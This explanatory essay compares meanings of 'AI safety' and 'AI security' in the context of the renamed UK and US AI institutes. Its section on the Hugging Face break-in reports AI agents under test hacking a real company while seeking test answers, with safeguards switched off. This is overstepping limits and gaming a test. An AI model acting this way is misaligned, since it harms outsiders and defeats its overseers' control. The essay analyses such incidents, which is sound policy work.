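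Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how engineers put numbers on tolerable risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies technology policy, and Heidy Khlaaf was previously a safety engineer at OpenAI. For example, they cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He considered this comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. Engineers also grade safety systems by how often they may fail when needed. The strictest of four grades allows at most one failure for every 10,000 times the system is needed.

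Starr wanted experts to estimate a risk and society's decision-makers to decide how much of it the public should bear. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no agreed risk limits, so companies have in effect set their own. In the US center's DeepSeek evaluation, for example, American models complied with far fewer malicious requests than a DeepSeek model did, but the comparison cannot show whether the American rate was tolerable.

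Alignment researchers usually have larger dangers in mind. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) collects several such definitions. One, from a group that included prominent AI researchers, describes the problem as advanced systems that "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. This definition covers a model that helps someone start a pandemic, but not one that rejects job applicants because of their race. The field has also used broader definitions. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleagues wrote of "unintended and harmful behavior" from poorly designed systems, a description that could include small accidents.

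For civil society groups, safety starts with the people whom AI is already harming. The Ada Lovelace Institute relied on this meaning when it objected to dropping work on bias, and Kamala Harris used it in her 2023 speech in London. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that safety researchers often treat discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy as marginal. They argue that AI safety should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that people judge each project on its merits.

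Even their broad definition leaves out some of what campaigners want. For example, citizens might object to a machine deciding their benefits claims even if the government's software makes few mistakes and treats every group equally. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard such questions about power and legitimacy as important but mostly separate from preventing harm.

National security officials define "security" in terms of attackers. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* contrasts their aim of fighting AI-based threats and crime with the aim of building reliable and ethical systems. The officials' definition is the closest to Kyle's announcement in Munich.

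### Two meanings of "security"

"Security" is also ambiguous. Experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and data theft, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). The UK government used the term this way in its 2023 founding paper. But when Kyle renamed the institute, he mainly meant protecting the country from people who use AI.

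The difference matters because a chatbot can endanger the public without any breach of its own security, for example by answering a request for help with a weapon. The AI Security Institute's tests for dangerous capabilities therefore concern national security more than "AI security" in the technical sense. Its tests of jailbreaks concern both, because a jailbreak is an attack on the model's safeguards.

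Some researchers want to distinguish safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attacks on an AI system.

If Alice is worried only about noise on the line, she can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and a different answer tells him that the message has changed. An attacker could defeat this by changing the message and calculating a new checksum. Alice then needs a code that also depends on a secret key, which she shares only with Bob:

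- Against accidents: S = CRC(m), which anyone can calculate from the message m.
- Against attackers: S = MAC(m, k), which requires the key k as well.

The same distinction affects how people test AI models. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. That might be tolerable if the failures are random, but an attacker will search for wording that causes one and use it repeatedly. Testers who measure average behaviour could miss that wording, while a search limited to deliberate attacks could overlook a mistake that affects thousands of ordinary users.

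Lin and colleagues also describe how security failures can cause safety failures, and vice versa. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can make it crash, and propagandists can exploit a model's existing biases. Some remedies also conflict, since training a model heavily against attacks might make it less accurate or less fair in normal use. A body that tested only for security might therefore recommend a change without noticing its side effects.

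This argument supports using two words, but it does not settle how many institutes a government needs. Lin and colleagues want a clear boundary so that funders and regulators can match the remedy to the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together more closely. A government could do both with separate teams in one institute.

### Four cases

The table shows what each of the four meanings of "safety" covers in four cases. Some people hold more than one of these views, so a column may not match everything a particular engineer or campaigner believes.

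| Case | Engineering: intolerable risk | Alignment: catastrophe and loss of control | Civil society: discrimination and present harms | National security: hostile actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased benefits decision | Only if it damages health or property | No | Yes | No, unless someone tampered with the system |
| Help with a biological weapon | Disputed | Yes, if it could lead to mass deaths | Rarely the priority | Yes |
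| A chatbot that encourages self-harm | Yes | Only as a small example of a system behaving badly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, in a limited form | Only indirectly | Partly, since the intrusion was real but no hostile person ordered it |

The engineering meaning covers a broad range of causes but a narrow range of harms. The ISO/IEC guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, which leaves out discrimination. An engineer who followed the guide strictly would have to show that losing the benefit made a claimant ill or damaged their property, while a civil rights lawyer would object to the unfair treatment itself.

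Engineers could also disagree about the biological weapon. A developer can easily foresee that someone will ask for help with one, so such a request seems to count as foreseeable misuse. Khlaaf and Myers West take a stricter view. They accept that misuse is a real concern, but distinguish general tests of what a model can do from analysis of the hazards in a particular system used for a particular purpose.

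A remit based on hostile actors leaves its clearest gap in the self-harm case. A vulnerable person could die, yet there is no attacker and no catastrophe on the scale that alignment researchers usually discuss. The UK institute covers part of this through its research on psychological wellbeing. Courts may address more of it. Marcus reports in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Florida is suing OpenAI over risks to children.

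Counting the boxes would be a poor way to choose a remit, because the cases differ in scale. A successful biological attack could kill far more people than one faulty chatbot. But a government would also have to consider likelihood, and biased decisions and harmful conversations can happen every day.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes an "intrusion" by an autonomous AI system and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents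 were its own.

For Hugging Face, this was a security breach. An intruder had reached its data without permission, and the company had to contain the attack and find out whether it had affected customers, just as it would have if the intruder had been a criminal. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly tells other defenders that although the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, the precautions they should take were not.

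For OpenAI, the same event was a safety failure in the engineering sense. It had asked the agents to show their hacking skills in a closed test, and they attacked a real company instead. OpenAI (2026) explained in its preliminary account that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", but the developer had still failed to keep a dangerous system from harming an outsider.

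OpenAI shifted between the two words. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Three days after the announcement, a spokesperson called it "an important moment for AI safety" (Fortune, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Both descriptions were accurate. OpenAI's first statement had already listed better alignment, stronger monitoring and tighter controls on its tests among the improvements it needed.

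The case is hard to fit into a definition based on intent. Lin and colleagues have human adversaries in mind, such as hackers, criminals or disloyal employees. They explain that a safety flaw can become a security risk, but in their examples an attacker exploits the flaw. In this case, one company's safety failure became another's security breach without a human attacker.

Commentators disagreed about how far the agents were out of control. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, argued that they had not formed a goal of their own and were "just trying to cheat on a test". OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that might have stopped them. Marcus is right that this was much less alarming than agents forming their own goals would have been. But alignment researchers also worry about systems that pursue an assigned goal by means nobody wanted, as these agents did.

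Khlaaf rejected the story of machines going rogue as a distraction from the real problem. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, she told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. That is a serious criticism of how OpenAI ran the test, but it does not explain why the agents tried to get out, so an investigator would need to examine both their behaviour and the barriers around them. The UK institute's accident with agents that July raised the same two problems.

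An AI model's safety filter that treats every question about an attack as suspicious protects the public from some criminals, but it can also obstruct the people repairing the damage. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack against it with leading AI models, their filters blocked some of the material, so its staff turned to an open model that they could run themselves. OpenAI later gave the company access to its models without the usual restrictions.

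### Does a security remit leave out too much?

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected on the day of the British renaming. Its main complaint in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) was that the institute would now study only harms with a "clear perpetrator". The group compared this to ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe and worrying only about who is flying it. Its examples were AI failures in electricity grids, water systems and financial markets, which could cause harm without anyone intending it.

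The criticism was partly mistaken about Britain, where the institute's research on loss of control continued and grew. It fits the American center better, because Lutnick dropped system autonomy from the list of named risks. Both bodies remain weak on ordinary malfunctions, such as an AI system misreading a sensor and cutting off a town's electricity without escaping control or helping an attacker. Their published evaluations largely concern other dangers.

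The best reply is that a laboratory for frontier models is the wrong place to look for most such failures. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that engineers cannot make an AI system safe through technical choices about the model alone, and must also examine where people use it, whom it affects and which institutions oversee it. A model tester may lack an energy regulator's knowledge of how a control room works.

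Dobbe's argument also limits what the institutes can claim about security. If a model's safety depends on its setting, a good laboratory score cannot show that a hospital or an army can use it safely. The reply therefore answers the complaint that the institutes should test every possible malfunction, but only if someone else tests AI where people use it.

### Secrecy and military use

Critics also expect a security body to be secretive. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies already hide details of their models for commercial reasons, and that military classification also hides how armed forces use them. Together, these two kinds of secrecy make it hard for outsiders to find out whether a system works or who accepted its risks.

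Britain's record is the best reply to critics who fear that a security remit will make a testing body secretive. The UK institute publishes its research while working with the security agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It kept sensitive biology results secret under its old name too. The American halt on publication shows that the critics' fear is realistic, but Britain's experience suggests that a security remit does not by itself cause secrecy. It does give officials an easy reason to withhold results, including merely embarrassing ones.

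Khlaaf's main objection to the British change concerned military use. In AI Now's statement on the renaming, she interpreted the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI in defence. She warned that such models have security weaknesses and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would pass models that were not ready.

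The institute does not certify any model as safe and has no power to approve weapons. But a ministry that wants to use a model could still cite an encouraging test result, even if the testers never meant it as approval. Khlaaf and Myers West explain why this would be a mistake by comparing AI with aviation, where officials approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than testing "vehicles" in general. Similarly, a model's score on puzzles or hacking exercises is little evidence of whether it can reliably identify a military target.

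Their comparison of the institute with Task Force Lima is less fair. Task Force Lima was a US Defense Department group that evaluated AI models for military use, while the British institute mainly tests whether models endanger the public. There is no public evidence that British forces have deployed a model because of the institute's tests. Khlaaf's demand that evaluators be kept separate from industry partnerships is easier to defend, because the government has an agreement with Anthropic.

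Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations had already changed the meaning of "safety", replacing the analysis of specific hazards with general tests of capability and alignment. Restoring the word to the institutes' names would therefore not satisfy them. They think the change in meaning helped politicians mock safety. In his Paris speech, JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" but also called for "reliable power plants", which are reliable partly because of traditional safety engineering.

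Their complaint about missing risk limits still applies. Their 2025 criticism of safety researchers for speculating about models that act autonomously and cause harm has held up less well, because a year later autonomous agents broke into a real company during a test. The break-in makes autonomous action hard to dismiss as hypothetical, though it does not prove predictions of human extinction right.

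### Innovation and accountability

The American name attracted a different criticism because it includes "innovation", a goal that safety tests might obstruct. The day after Lutnick's announcement, Paulo Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language about national security standards somewhat contradictory.

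In a second article that July, Carvao (2025) described the renaming as a choice between two visions of AI governance, one that puts long-term risk and public accountability first and another that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". He argued that language is never neutral, because how people describe an institution reflects how they understand its purpose.

One good reply is that officials under Biden had also argued that safety helps innovation, so the goals need not conflict. Another is that the old institute had no power over developers either and offered only limited accountability. Lutnick also kept most of the institute's testing functions, so "above all" is too strong a description of the center's daily work.

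Carvao was more persuasive about priorities. If a test finds a serious flaw shortly before an important product launch, a body that exists to support innovation has a reason to stay quiet. Publishing results would reduce that temptation, because customers and members of Congress could see the center's findings. The later order to stop publishing therefore strengthened his case more than the new name did.

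### The case for a narrow remit

Defenders can argue that a small technical body should concentrate on what only it can do. Ministers made this argument in 2023 for national security tests, which need secret knowledge. Universities and charities can study bias in hiring software without a security clearance. The UK institute had roughly 100 staff, according to The Star, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. If it added every harm to its programme, it might test all of them badly.

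However, in 2023 the UK government also justified public testing on the grounds that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality or consistency. That problem applies to research on bias as much as to research on biological risks. The institute can also negotiate access to unreleased models, which a charity may lack. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to put weapons first but a weaker reason to exclude bias completely.

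Starr distinguished the risk of a single event that kills many people from the risk that each individual faces. He observed that military organisations and autocratic governments give too much weight to the first, while democracies consider both. An institute that studies mainly mass-casualty attacks can still be part of a democratic system if the government pays serious attention to individual risks elsewhere.

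Political support is another argument for narrowness. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to associate AI safety with emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios in February 2025 that he feared people would treat safety as a censorship issue. Lutnick largely did so in June when he accused the previous administration of censorship. By contrast, the House science committee voted unanimously for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", so the word "security" can attract support from both parties.

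That support has not protected the American center much. The White House removed the center's director and stopped its publications even though its published tests concentrated on national security. Dropping subjects because they are controversial also has a drawback. Discrimination is controversial partly because groups disagree about who suffers it, and that disagreement makes independent measurements more valuable. A minister could reasonably decide that saving the rest of the institute is worth losing them, but should admit that this is a political trade and not a scientific judgement about which harms are real.

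The remaining argument is that regulators should handle other harms because, unlike the two testing bodies, they can compel people to act. Regulators also see how an organisation uses a model, which is the context Dobbe considers essential. This is probably the strongest argument for a narrow remit in the case of a biased benefits decision.

Relying on regulators works only if they know what to look for. Many organisations may build on the same model, and each regulator might see only a few of the resulting errors. A central laboratory could find the common cause and tell them all. Governments could solve this without restoring the old remit by requiring the testing body to help any regulator that suspects a problem with an underlying model.

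### Does the word matter?

Some people on both sides consider the names a distraction. The Center for AI Policy saw no point in debating the name and would have accepted an "American AI Security Institute" that still worked on both misuse and technical failure. Sestito doubted that the change would make much difference because earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". He was talking about AI policy in general, and the UK institute's discovery of flaws in leading models seems to count against his claim.

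Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a better reason to care about these definitions, which is that a field's boundaries influence who receives funding, which researchers collaborate and whom politicians treat as experts. If "AI safety" means only preventing catastrophe, a minister may invite a specialist in rogue AI to a meeting but not someone who studies wrongful benefits decisions. "AI security" could bring in more intelligence officials and fewer of both kinds of researcher. These effects are plausible, though the influence of a name would be hard to separate from that of the minister who chose it.

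In their guide, ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid "safety" and "safe" as descriptions where possible, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. They prefer words that state the objective, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The name "Frontier AI Testing Institute" would follow that advice and describe what both bodies do. Ministers would still have to publish a list of the harms the institute tests for, because the name would not make clear whether they include bias.
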